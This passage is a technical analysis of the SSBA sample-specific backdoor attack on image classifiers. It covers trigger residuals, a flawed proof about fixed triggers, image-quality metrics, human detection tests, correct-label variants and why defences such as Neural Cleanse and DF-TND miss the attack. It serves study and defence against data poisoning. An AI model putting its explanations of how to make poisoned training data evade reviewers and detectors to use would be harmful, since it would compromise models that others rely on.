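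But the guess is untested. The first step would be to measure whether the residuals of two faces are more alike than those of two ImageNet photographs. The two experiments also used different encoders, each trained on its own dataset, and the one trained on faces may produce more uniform residuals. Li and colleagues could have checked this with little extra work, since they had already poisoned each dataset with the other dataset's encoder. But they report the results of swapping triggers between images only when the encoder was trained on the same dataset.

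The input-aware attack was tested on VGGFace, a dataset similar to the faces used in the SSBA experiments. Both sets had 100 people and images 224 pixels wide, with about 39,000 training images in VGGFace and 30,000 in the SSBA set. On VGGFace, the classifier gave a wrong answer for only 17.5% of the images carrying a trigger made for another image, and that figure includes ordinary mistakes. The similarity of faces therefore does not rule out exclusive triggers. At most, it explains why SSBA's residuals transfer between images when nothing in the training discourages it. The comparison is imperfect because the input-aware triggers are visible, and a classifier can probably tell visible patterns apart more easily than faint ones.

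### How residuals can differ and still share a signal

As with IsBad, triggers that fail on other images can still share something that a classifier detects, so SSBA's residuals on ImageNet could still have something in common despite the drop to 23.3%. For example, suppose an attacker picks four pixels and makes their values even by subtracting 1 from any odd value.

| Image | Original values | Residual | Resulting values |
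|---|---|---|---|
| A, with its own residual | 100, 57, 34, 201 | 0, −1, 0, −1 | 100, 56, 34, 200 |
| B, with its own residual | 83, 12, 47, 90 | −1, 0, −1, 0 | 82, 12, 46, 90 |
| B, with A's residual | 83, 12, 47, 90 | 0, −1, 0, −1 | 83, 11, 47, 89 |

A and B have different residuals, and A's residual fails completely on B, leaving all four values odd. Yet every properly poisoned image has four even values in known places. A defender would find no fixed pattern by comparing residuals, but would immediately find the rule by checking which values are even in the finished images.

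SSBA's encoder follows no rule as simple as this, but its results on ImageNet show the same pattern. A residual almost always works on the image it was computed for and mostly fails on another. The classifier assigned 99.5% of test images with their own residuals to the target label, even though neither the images nor their residuals were in the training set. It could not have done this by memorising 10,000 separate residuals, so it must have learned something that the encoder's outputs have in common.

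The ASR of at least 99.9% on triggered COCO photographs supports this conclusion. The result is most striking for the classifier trained only on aligned faces, which was given pictures of kitchens, animals and streets, so what it had learned to detect did not depend on the presence of a face.

The equally high figures for random noise are weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues give no figure for the same images without a trigger. A classifier may barely distinguish between noise images, so it could put them all in one class. If it was trained to associate faint noise with the target label, it might even predict that label for pure noise alone. Running the classifiers on the untriggered noise images would have shown whether the trigger was responsible for the high figures.

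Swapping the encoders between the datasets left the ASR at 99.4% or more, so the encoder has evidently learned a way to write a string into pictures that does not depend on the type of picture it saw in training. But in each case the same encoder produced both the training and test triggers, so the experiment does not show whether residuals from one encoder would activate a backdoor built with the other. If so, the two encoders would share a signal, and a defender could train their own encoder to search for backdoors built with someone else's.

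### One function behind all the residuals

An appendix to *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes sample-specific attacks from the attacker's side. The attacker applies a single embedding function δ to every image, and "sample-specific" means only that the differences δ(x₁) − x₁ and δ(x₂) − x₂ are not the same. On this view, SSBA effectively has one trigger, the trained encoder together with its string. Blended would also count as sample-specific, since its residuals vary too.

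A single function produces all of SSBA's triggers, so they are not independent of each other. That alone proves little about what they share, because almost any procedure is a function. An attacker could draw fresh random noise for each image and keep a list of which noise went with which image. That list would also be a single function, but its outputs would have no regularity for a classifier to learn beyond the general presence of noise. SSBA's classifier recognizes triggers in images it has never seen, so δ must leave a regular trace.

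A defender who could recover δ would have the whole trigger, but Xiang and colleagues call this an open problem for functions as complex as an autoencoder. Their own detector approximates the trigger as a single fixed change to the network's activations after its first few layers. This makes sense if residuals with different pixels have similar effects on those activations.

### Reusing one residual on every image

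If the residuals share a signal, how much does the variation around it matter to the classifier? In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) removed the variation and compared the results. They mainly wanted to explain why SSBA, which Yiming Li had also co-written the paper on, fails when the attacker leaves the labels correct. They suspected that varying triggers are harder to learn.

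One experiment compared ordinary SSBA with three attacks that each added a single fixed trigger to every poisoned image. The three triggers were residuals, obtained by picking three SSBA images at random and subtracting the clean originals. For each attack, ResNet-18 classifiers were trained at several poisoning rates on 100 ImageNet classes with 500 training images each.

All three fixed versions had a higher ASR than ordinary SSBA at every poisoning rate. The gap was widest at low rates such as 1%, where it exceeded 30 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues found the same ranking for WaNet, after converting its image changes into fixed residuals in the same way. The variation that is supposed to protect SSBA from defenders therefore forces the attacker to poison more images to get the same ASR.

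However, fixing the residual also changed how well it was hidden. SSBA's encoder fits each residual to its image and tends to put the stronger changes where the texture hides them. A residual taken from a photograph of gravel and pasted onto a clear sky is no longer hidden, and that alone may make it easier for the classifier to detect. A fairer test would compare fixed and varying residuals that stand out equally from their images. The experiment also used only three residuals, so it is uncertain how much the gap depends on which ones were chosen.

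Another set of results in the same paper shows how large the drawback can be. Zhu and colleagues ran SSBA in its usual form, with changed labels, but poisoned only a few hundred images. They poisoned the same number for WaNet, whose trigger they also class as sample-specific.

| Data and poisoned images | Network | SSBA: ASR | WaNet: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes, 400 images (0.8%) | ResNet-18 | 1.8% | 40.8% |
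| 100 ImageNet classes, 400 images (0.8%) | VGG-16 | 1.5% | 76.4% |
| 20 people from VGGFace2, 320 images (4%) | ResNet-18 | 8.8% | 29.3% |
| 20 people from VGGFace2, 320 images (4%) | VGG-16 | 9.2% | 71.9% |

Random guessing would produce an ASR of 1% with 100 classes and 5% with 20 people, so SSBA barely worked. Li and colleagues had reached more than 95% at a poisoning rate of 2%, which was 2,000 images in their ImageNet subset and about 600 in their face data. The number of poisoned images may therefore matter more than the percentage. Zhu and colleagues also used images 128 pixels wide instead of 224.

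WaNet's changes also vary between images, yet the classifiers learned them from the same few hundred examples. Variation alone therefore cannot explain why SSBA fails at these rates. The type of signal also matters, and the faint pattern that SSBA's encoder adds seems particularly hard to learn from so few images.

### A theorem and its missing assumption

Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that the advantage of fixed triggers is fundamental. According to the theorem, if two attackers poison the same clean images with additive triggers, a model attacked with a fixed trigger is, on average, at least as confident in the target label for triggered images as one attacked with sample-specific triggers.

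The theorem replaces the neural network with a simpler model, kernel regression, in which every training image votes for its own label. The weight of a vote depends on how close the training image v is to the new image u:

K(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)

Here ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the two images, computed from their pixel values, and γ is a positive number that sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Let C be the total weight of the clean training images, C_t the part of it that comes from the target class, and P the total weight of the poisoned images, which all vote for the target label. The confidence in the target label is then

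(C_t + P) / (C + P)

For example, if C is 100, C_t is 1 and P is 300, the confidence is 301/400, or about 75%. If P falls to 150, the confidence falls to 151/250, or about 60%. Because C_t is smaller than C, a larger P always means more confidence. The attack that places the poisoned training images closer to the triggered test image therefore produces higher confidence.

Take a test image x and a training image xᵢ that the attacker has poisoned. If both carry the same residual r, it cancels out, and their squared distance is ‖x − xᵢ‖², as it was without the trigger. If the test image carries r and the training image carries a different residual rᵢ, the squared distance is

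‖x − xᵢ‖² + ‖r − rᵢ‖² + 2(r − rᵢ)·(x − xᵢ)

The second term is never negative, so it moves the images apart and makes P smaller. This matches the intuition that different triggers make poisoned images less alike. The third term can be positive or negative, and it is negative when the difference between the residuals opposes the difference between the images. The last step of the proof works only if this term is not negative, but Zhu and colleagues neither show this nor list it as an assumption.

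Blended shows how the step can fail. If we treat its residual λ(t − x) as a trigger that varies between images, the difference between two residuals is −λ(x − xᵢ), which points in the opposite direction to the difference between the images. Mixing every image with the same overlay therefore shrinks the distance between two of them to (1 − λ)‖x − xᵢ‖. A fixed residual would leave that distance at ‖x − xᵢ‖, so P is larger with the varying one. In the proof's set-up, the varying residual would be easier to learn than the fixed one, which is the opposite of the theorem's conclusion.

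If the residuals were unrelated to the images, the third term would be close to zero on average and the conclusion would usually hold. But SSBA's residuals depend on the images, so the term's sign is unknown until it is measured. Anyone with the encoder could do this in a few minutes, since it requires only clean images and their residuals.

The other assumptions are explicit but strong: the training images come from a uniform distribution, the classes are equally large, and the network behaves like kernel regression. Zhu and colleagues take this last idea from the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which describes how extremely wide networks learn, but their proof uses the simple distance formula above. Pixel distance is a poor guide to which images a real network treats as similar, since two photographs of the same dog can be far apart by this measure. The theorem's conclusion is also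 only that the fixed trigger does at least as well, which would not imply a gap of 30 points even if the proof were complete. The experiment is much better evidence than the theorem that SSBA's varying residuals are harder to learn.

Wu and colleagues found a further hint by measuring how sharply a backdoored classifier's error on poisoned images changes when its weights change slightly. On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 10%, the error could be very sensitive for SSBA, WaNet and the input-aware attack, which all have sample-specific triggers. For three attacks with shared triggers, it was less sensitive than the error on clean images, as one would expect if networks learn a fixed pattern more robustly. But the error was also very sensitive for BadNets, whose patch never changes.

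## How visible the residuals are and how this is measured

Li and colleagues call SSBA's residuals invisible. They measure invisibility with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the ℓ∞ norm, and SSBA scores far worse than Blended on both. They still maintain that SSBA's images look more natural. This is possible because both metrics measure how much an image has changed, and people notice some changes much more easily than others of the same size.

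### Four measures of image difference

Let X be a clean image and Y its poisoned version. Each consists of N values between 0 and 255, three for every pixel. PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the two images:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (Xᵢ − Yᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher PSNR means more similar images. The square root of the MSE is a typical error per value, which is easier to picture than decibels:

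typical error = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

At a PSNR of 20 dB, the typical error is 25.5 levels out of 255, and at 40 dB it is 2.55. *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (2025) gives 30 to 50 dB as the usual range for satisfactory quality, which corresponds to typical errors of about 8 to 0.8 levels. PSNR doesn't depend on where the errors are. Moving the scattered errors of a noisy image into one corner would leave its PSNR unchanged but make the errors easier to notice.

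The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the norm reflects only the one that changes most. One bright speck gives a very high ℓ∞ norm even if nobody would notice it, while a large logo that changes each pixel by 20 levels gives a low one.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) also considers the pattern of the change. *Stego Battlefield* (2026), a study of hidden data in images, includes the standard formula:

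SSIM(X, Y) = (2μ_X μ_Y + c₁)(2σ_XY + c₂) / [(μ_X² + μ_Y² + c₁)(σ_X² + σ_Y² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness and σ² the variance, a measure of contrast. The covariance σ_XY is high if both images get brighter and darker in the same places. The constants c₁ ≈ 6.5 and c₂ ≈ 58.5 keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical images score 1. Software usually applies the formula to many small windows and averages the results.

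The next table applies the formula to three changes with the same typical error of 10 levels. In each case the original area has an average brightness of 100.

| Change | Original area | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 10 levels brighter | Any | 28.1 dB | 0.995 |
| Random noise | Strong texture (standard deviation 50) | 28.1 dB | 0.98 |
| Random noise | Completely plain | 28.1 dB | 0.37 |

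PSNR is the same for all three, but SSIM drops sharply for noise on a plain surface, where people would also notice it most. SSIM's weakness is that it averages over the whole image. A 20 × 20 pixel patch covers less than 1% of a 224 × 224 image, so even if it looks nothing like what it replaced, the average falls by only about 0.01.

LPIPS, short for "learned perceptual image patch similarity", replaces pixels with the responses of an image-recognition network:

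LPIPS(X, Y) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (φ_l(X)_hw − φ_l(Y)_hw)‖²

For each layer l of the network, φ_l(X)_hw is the list of responses at position (h, w), scaled to length 1. The weights w_l set how much each response counts, and H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer's grid. Identical images score 0, so a lower score is better here.

LPIPS is meant to approximate human vision, but it does not always match what people see. In *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), StegaStamp left noticeable marks on a face despite a fairly low LPIPS, while the distortion on a photograph of an object was less noticeable despite a much higher LPIPS. These are a few selected pictures, so they show only that LPIPS and human judgment can disagree. SSBA's encoder is also trained to keep LPIPS low, so a low LPIPS would partly reflect that training, whether or not people could see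 the changes.

### What SSBA's scores mean in pixels

Li and colleagues report PSNR and ℓ∞ for all three attacks. The typical errors below are calculated from the PSNRs and are approximate because each PSNR is an average over many images.

| Attack | ImageNet subset: PSNR | Typical error | ℓ∞ | Faces: PSNR | Typical error | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25.6 dB | 13.3 | 235.6 | 25.6 dB | 13.4 | 229.7 |
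| Blended | 45.8 dB | 1.3 | 23.4 | 45.7 dB | 1.3 | 23.4 |
| SSBA | 27.2 dB | 11.1 | 83.2 | 28.7 dB | 9.4 | 91.1 |

SSBA changes a typical pixel value by about 11 levels on the ImageNet subset, and the largest change in an image averages 83 levels, a third of the full range. Both PSNRs are below 30 dB, the usual threshold for satisfactory quality. If people overlook the residual, the image content must be masking it.

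SSBA scores only 1.6 dB better than the solid white square used by BadNets because the score averages squared error over the whole image, and SSBA's moderate changes across the image average to nearly the same error as drastic changes to a few pixels. The square changes only 400 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.8%. If d is the typical error inside the square, the MSE of the whole image is 0.008d², and the typical error of the whole image is about 0.09d. The 13.3 levels measured over the whole image for BadNets therefore correspond to a change of about 150 levels inside the square.

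Blended's high scores can also be predicted from its trigger. In this experiment it used the same square as BadNets at 10% strength, so every pixel difference should be a tenth as large. This would raise PSNR by 20 dB and divide the ℓ∞ norm by ten, and the measured values are very close to that. Inside the square, Blended's typical change is about 15 levels, slightly more than SSBA's 11. Its PSNR is high mainly because more than 99% of the image is unchanged.

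The choice of measure can decide which attack looks stealthier. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023) adds the ℓ0 norm, the number of altered pixels, to ℓ∞, SSIM and LPIPS. A corner patch does well on ℓ0 even if it is easy to see, while SSBA does badly because it alters pixels across the whole image. Of the attacks compared, including SSBA, only the paper's own trigger did well on all four measures.

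### Whether SSBA looks more natural than Blended

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Blended scores better on both of their measures, but write that its triggers are still "quite obvious, especially when the background is dark". The remark about dark backgrounds fits the formula for the Blended residual, λ(t − x). A white overlay at 10% strength adds about 25 levels to a black pixel and nothing to a white one. A square trigger also has straight edges and always sits in the same corner, so it's easier to recognise than a change of similar size scattered through grass or fur.

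The paper's evidence is a figure with a few sample images. Red boxes show readers where to look for the BadNets and Blended squares, while SSBA's residual has no single place to mark. The claim is plausible, but a figure like this is a very weak test of it.

A proper test needs people who do not know which images are poisoned. *WaNet* (2021), the paper on the image-warping attack, set the pattern for such tests. Its participants first learned how the attacks work and then judged 50 pictures of traffic signs, half of them poisoned. The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers. Guessing gives about 50%, so a trigger that nobody can detect should score about the same. WaNet scored 28%, four times the rate of the best earlier attack in the test. The test did not include SSBA.

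*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test that did include SSBA. For each attack, 40 briefed participants judged ten poisoned and ten clean images apiece, which gave 800 answers.

| Attack | Poisoned images judged clean | Clean images judged poisoned | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
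| SSBA | 33.8% | 34.8% | 34.3% |
| WaNet | 42.3% | 28.5% | 35.4% |

SSBA was much harder to spot than Blended, but participants still recognised about two thirds of its poisoned images, clearly more than they would have by guessing. The result supports only part of Li and colleagues' claim, because they compared SSBA with a faint corner square, whereas Blended in this study mixed a second picture into the whole image. Nobody seems to have tested SSBA against the corner square with human viewers. The study is also not fully independent, since Baoyuan Wu co-wrote both papers.

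The trigger Wang and colleagues proposed in the same paper was a dog harness, so the test probably used photographs of dogs. Fur's fine texture suits SSBA's encoder. Faces have more smooth skin, so SSBA might well have done worse in a test with faces, even though its PSNR is higher on them.

Reviewers who recognised two thirds of the poisoned images could not clean a dataset by eye, because they would also flag many clean images. Suppose reviewers with the same error rates checked 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. They would flag about 66 poisoned images and 313 clean ones, so only about one flagged image in six would be poisoned. With 20 poisoned images, the proportion would be about one in 27. Real reviewers would presumably flag fewer images if they expected few to be poisoned, but they would then also miss more of the poisoned ones.

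PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare a poisoned image with its clean original, but as Wang and colleagues point out, a person who inspects a dataset never sees the two side by side. That person may miss a change that would be easy to see in a direct comparison, or may notice a small change because its pattern looks strange.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested a newer trigger designed for datasets enlarged with computer-generated images. Twenty participants, who also knew what triggers look like, tried to find the poisoned image among five and did no better than chance. The task and images were different, so the result is not directly comparable with SSBA's 34.3%, but it suggests that attackers can make triggers even harder to see than SSBA's.

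### What StegaStamp's figures add

SSBA takes its encoder from StegaStamp, for which more measurements exist. Tancik and colleagues trained four StegaStamp models, each for a different message length, and averaged each measure over 500 images. The typical errors can again be calculated from the PSNRs.

| Message length | PSNR | Typical error | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 29.9 dB | 8.2 | 0.930 | 0.100 |
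| 100 bits | 28.5 dB | 9.6 | 0.905 | 0.101 |
| 150 bits | 26.5 dB | 12.1 | 0.876 | 0.128 |
| 200 bits | 21.8 dB | 20.8 | 0.793 | 0.184 |

Increasing the message from 50 to 100 bits raises the typical error only slightly and barely changes LPIPS, but going from 100 to 200 bits more than doubles the error. SSBA uses 100 bits, and its PSNRs of 27.2 and 28.7 dB are close to StegaStamp's at that length.

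These averages over whole images can hide residuals that are visible in large smooth areas, which Tancik and colleagues acknowledge sometimes happens. The SSIM example above suggests why: the same noise barely changes the score on a strong texture but lowers it sharply on a plain surface. An attacker could poison only richly textured images to avoid this, though Li and colleagues did not select their images this way.

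SSBA's scores are better than its message length alone would suggest. It has about 500 pixels per bit, compared with 800 for StegaStamp's 200-bit model, yet its typical error is about half as large. One possible reason is that SSBA's encoder learned a weaker signal that does not have to survive printing. This would fit a test in which Wang and colleagues printed SSBA images, photographed the prints and gave the photographs to backdoored classifiers. The attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 0% for dog images and from 96.1% to 6.7% for food images, whereas StegaStamp's own decoder reads nearly all its bits after printing and photographing. But the classifiers may rely on finer details than a decoder would, so the test does not settle how the encoder was trained.

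In 2019, Tancik and colleagues compared StegaStamp with three other learned encoders at 400 × 400 pixels, and StegaStamp had the best PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. One of the other encoders, HiDDeN, had to be enlarged from 128 × 128 pixels for this comparison. At its original size, where it hides only 30 bits, HiDDeN scored better than StegaStamp on all three measures.

*WARP* (2026), a more recent benchmark for invisible watermarks, found that StegaStamp had the worst image quality of all the methods tested, with the lowest PSNR, the lowest SSIM and the highest LPIPS. It attributed this to the strong changes StegaStamp makes to images in exchange for robustness. *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* (2026) measured StegaStamp again with 100 bits and got 29.3 to 30.1 dB and an SSIM of 0.89 to 0.91, close to the original figures. The new method in that paper exceeds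 36 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4 levels. An attacker building a sample-specific trigger today could therefore start from encoders that alter images much less, although a classifier might not learn the backdoor from a weaker residual.

Good scores would not guarantee invisibility. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) lists measurements for individual watermarked photographs, and the measures often conflict. One image has a PSNR of 36.9 dB and an LPIPS of 0.178, while another has a worse PSNR of 31.0 dB but a much better LPIPS of 0.056. Magnifying the residuals also revealed structured flaws in images with competitive PSNRs.

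### Seven measures in one benchmark

Wu and colleagues compared the attacks in their benchmark on seven measures of image quality. The first is SSIM. The second, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares two whole collections of images, and the third, BRISQUE, rates a single image. The other four use CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, to rate an image's quality, noisiness, naturalness and realism. BRISQUE and the CLIP scores do not need the clean image, so they are closer to the situation of a reviewer, who would not have it.

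For most attacks, the poisoned images scored much like the clean ones. Wu and colleagues present the scores as charts. The two exceptions they discuss are a trigger made of slow, wave-like changes, which had a poor FID, and the input-aware attack, whose patterns are plainly visible. SSBA is therefore in the large group that these measures barely separate from clean images. WaNet and Blended are in the same group, yet viewers caught Blended 98% of the time in the test by Wang and colleagues, so the measures are evidently not very sensitive to what people notice. The benchmark's images are also only 32 or 64 pixels wide, much smaller than those in the viewer test.

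The FID scores don't measure the residual alone, because Wu and colleagues compare the poisoned images with clean images of the target class. SSBA's poisoned images mostly come from other classes, so part of the distance comes from differences in subject, such as between a truck and a fish. A reviewer could still use this mismatch to find the attack.

### The wrong label

In SSBA, a poisoned image's label doesn't match what the image shows. The viewers in the tests above saw no labels, so they couldn't use this mismatch to spot poisoned images.

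In the original experiments, the wrong labels would have been easy to notice. Li and colleagues gave 10,000 images the same target label in an ImageNet subset with 500 training images per class. Nearly all of them came from other classes, so the target class must have grown to about 10,450 images, 95% of them mislabeled. A simple count of the labels would have shown that this class was more than 20 times as large as any other. In the face dataset, about 91% of the pictures under the target person's name would have shown other people. Even at the lower poisoning rate of 2%, about 80% of the target class in the ImageNet subset would have been mislabeled.

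The residual's faintness matters only if nobody checks the labels, because someone who checked them on random pictures would also find the attack quickly. If 10% of the labels are wrong, checking 22 pictures gives a 90% chance of finding at least one wrong label. If 2% are wrong, it takes about 114 pictures. A single wrong label would not prove an attack, since ordinary datasets contain mistakes too, but many pictures mislabeled as the same class would look suspicious.

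### SSBA with correct labels

Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid wrong labels by poisoning only images that already belonged to the target class. In their subset of 100 ImageNet classes, they applied SSBA to 400 images of goldfish, 80% of the target class. The attack failed, with an ASR of 0.9% on both ResNet-18 and VGG-16, about the 1% expected from guessing. On 20 people from VGGFace2, the ASRs for the two networks were 4.2% and 4.7%, and guessing would give 5%.

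Zhu and colleagues offer two reasons. First, varying triggers are harder to learn than fixed ones, and they cite their experiment with fixed residuals as evidence. Second, the network can predict "goldfish" from a correctly labeled goldfish photograph without using the residual. In ordinary SSBA, the labels are false, so the network has to learn the residual to predict them.

To show how useful the real features are, they altered every training image with noise designed to disrupt those features, changing each pixel value by up to 16 levels. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 86.0% to 76.7% with VGG-16 and from 79.8% to 64.8% with ResNet-18, so the networks could evidently still learn the classes from damaged images. The result makes the explanation more credible, but it does not show directly that these features prevent a network from learning a trigger.

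The results for WaNet are better evidence. With VGG-16 and the same 400 poisoned images, its ASR was 76.4% with wrong labels and 2.2% with correct ones, so the labels made a large difference. SSBA fails with only 400 poisoned images even when the labels are wrong, so its failure with correct labels may be due mostly to the small number of poisoned images.

An attacker who leaves the labels correct can only poison images from the target class, which made up 1% of the training data in this experiment. Abad and colleagues found in a 2023 evaluation of triggers that SSBA needs a higher poisoning rate than BadNets, and that its ASR was at most 50% when they poisoned 0.5% of the data. A fairer test of the labels would use a dataset with a few large classes, such as CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class and would let an attacker poison up to 10% of the data without changing a label.

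Zhu and colleagues also multiplied the residual by factors of up to eight, which should lower PSNR by about 18 dB, but the ASR reached only 1.5%. At the higher strengths, the images showed visible blur and ripples along the edges of objects. By contrast, raising the strength of WaNet's warping from 0.5 to 2 increased its ASR from 1.4% to 60.0%, though the strongly warped images also looked suspicious.

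### Attributes as triggers

Zhu and colleagues concluded that a trigger for correctly labelled images has to be strong, and that a strong trigger escapes notice only if it looks like part of the picture. Their attack, BAAT ("backdoor attack with attribute trigger"), therefore changes something that people would accept as a normal feature of the scene. For faces, an editing program gives the person a tall purple hairstyle. For ImageNet photographs, another program makes the whole picture look like an oil painting. The labels stay correct, and the attacker later makes the same change to any image that they want the model to assign the target label.

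With the same numbers of poisoned images as before, BAAT reached an ASR of 78.2% to 80.6% on the faces and 59.3% to 66.4% on the ImageNet classes. It therefore works where SSBA fails, but far less reliably than SSBA with 10,000 wrong labels.

BAAT's changes are large and visible, so its stealth depends on what reviewers expect. Zhu and colleagues assume that reviewers don't know what the target person normally looks like and accept any picture whose content matches its label. A reviewer who opened one poisoned image might find nothing wrong, but one who looked through the whole class would see that four out of five pictures of the same person have tall purple hair, or that four out of five goldfish pictures are oil paintings.

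## Why detectors that look for one shared trigger miss SSBA

Li and colleagues tested SSBA against six defences published between 2018 and 2020. In almost every test, SSBA either went undetected or was harder to detect or remove than BadNets and Blended. The researchers attribute this to SSBA's lack of a shared trigger.

But SSBA's residuals also covered the whole image, while the other two attacks used a square in the corner. A defence might miss SSBA because its trigger varies from image to image, because the trigger is spread out, or because it is faint noise rather than a shape. Which of these matters most depends on how the defence works.

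Two of the six defences, Neural Cleanse and DF-TND, examine a trained model for signs of a backdoor. Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor without first checking whether one exists. STRIP and SentiNet check images as they reach the model, and Spectral Signatures checks the training data.

### Neural Cleanse: the smallest change that works on every image

Making a normal classifier label every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign requires changing a large part of each picture. If the classifier has a backdoor, adding a small trigger such as a yellow square is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues used this difference to build a detector in *Neural Cleanse*. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest single change that makes the classifier assign every image to that class, a procedure called trigger inversion. A class that needs an unusually small change is probably the target label.

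The search describes a change by a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

Where the mask is 0, the pixel keeps its colour, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For a candidate class y_t, the defender looks for the m and Δ that minimise the following sum over a set of clean images:

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

The first term is the classification loss, which is small if the model f assigns the changed images to y_t. The second adds up the mask values, so it favours changes to few pixels. The defender adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class y_t.

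This gives one mask size per class. An anomaly index then measures how far each size is from the rest:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose five classes need masks of size 20, 85, 95, 100 and 110. The median is 95, the distances from it are 75, 10, 0, 5 and 15, and the median distance is 10. The first class has an index of 75 / (10 × 1.4826), or about 5. The defender flags any class with an index above 2 whose mask is smaller than the median. In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2.

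The search looks for a single mask m and pattern Δ that work on every image, but SSBA has no such fixed pattern. The ResNet-18 results fit this explanation. SSBA had a lower anomaly index than BadNets and Blended. For those two attacks, the search recovered a pattern resembling the white square in the correct corner, while for SSBA it recovered a pattern that Li and colleagues call meaningless.

With VGG-16, SSBA again had the lowest index of the three attacks on the ImageNet subset, but it had the highest on the face dataset. Li and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse succeeds only if the pattern it recovers is also close to the real trigger, and that the pattern it recovered for SSBA was still meaningless.

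This is a stricter standard than the detector uses, since the detector flags a class by its index alone. A defender who only has to decide whether to reject a model doesn't need to recognise the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues correctly flagged two face-recognition models even though the recovered patterns differed from the real triggers in appearance and position. Those patterns still activated the neurons that the real triggers used. Li and colleagues don't report the same check on SSBA, which would have shown whether the "meaningless" pattern activated the backdoor.

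Neural Cleanse can also miss a fixed trigger if it is large. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested white squares of increasing size on traffic-sign images of 32 × 32 pixels. Once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the anomaly index fell below 2 and the trigger went undetected. They could detect larger triggers, covering up to 39% of the image, in a model with 1,283 classes, because making that model assign every image to a clean class took larger changes to the images.

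The same problem arises with a faint trigger that covers the whole image. If an attacker blends a cartoon into every image at 10% strength, the formula can express it exactly, with a mask value of 0.1 at every pixel. But in a 224 × 224 image, the mask values add up to about 5,000, compared with 400 for the white square and 40 for the same square at 10% strength. Neural Cleanse would flag the cartoon only if the clean classes needed much larger masks, or if the search found a smaller pattern that also activated the backdoor. SSBA could therefore have had a low index even if all its residuals had been identical.

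The detector is also less reliable than its first results suggested. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, tested it on 85 backdoored models, all with shared triggers, and 85 clean ones. It identified 48 of the backdoored models and correctly classified 54 of the clean ones. It found only four of the 15 backdoored ImageNet models. The researchers were proposing rival detectors, so they had little reason to optimize this one's performance.

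*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes two causes of such errors. The search can get stuck at a poor solution and miss even a simple patch. It can also find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class nobody has attacked. In one CIFAR-10 model, the recovered pattern looked like an aeroplane, so the model predicted "airplane". A miss by Neural Cleanse on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that an attack is unusually hard to detect.

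### DF-TND: exciting the network with noise

Neural Cleanse needs clean images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also developed DF-TND, the "data-free TrojanNet detector", to check a model when the defender has only its weights. The detector relies on an earlier observation that some neurons in a backdoored network respond unusually strongly to the trigger.

The defender starts with images of random noise. Using the same kind of mask and pattern as in Neural Cleanse, they change each one to excite the neurons in the layer just before the class scores as much as possible:

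maximise Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x′) − λ|m|

Here rᵢ is the response of neuron i. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and the search adjusts them too, so it can concentrate on the few neurons that respond most. No target class appears in the formula. The defender checks afterwards which class has benefited, by measuring how much the model's raw score for each class k, called the logit, has risen on average over N images:

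L_k = (1/N) Σᵢ [f_k(x′ᵢ) − f_k(xᵢ)]

If one class has risen far more than the others, it is probably the target label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this method on ten backdoored and ten clean models, using CIFAR-10 and a nine-class version of ImageNet. When it started from noise, the method reached an AUC of 0.99. This means that a randomly chosen backdoored model would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 99% of the time.

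The method failed against SSBA because the target class did not have the largest rise on either dataset, even though Li and colleagues had retuned the method to help it succeed. Its default settings were meant for CIFAR-10, so they tried nine combinations of the number of noise images and the weight λ, and kept the one that ranked the target class highest. A real defender could not do this, because they would not know the target class.

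However, the published DF-TND results cover only SSBA, not BadNets, so they don't show whether the retuned detector would have found even a white-square trigger in a model with 100 or 200 classes, many more than in DF-TND's original tests.

It is also doubtful that DF-TND fails because SSBA's trigger varies. In its original formulation, DF-TND gives every noise image its own mask and pattern and averages only the changes in the class scores, although Li and colleagues describe its search as a "universal adversarial attack", which suggests one pattern for all images. The same pixels therefore don't have to work on more than one image, but because of the penalty λ|m|, changing a few pixels must be able to strongly activate the neurons behind the backdoor. A signal spread thinly over the whole image may not meet that condition, whether or not it varies.

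### Fine-Pruning: removing idle neurons

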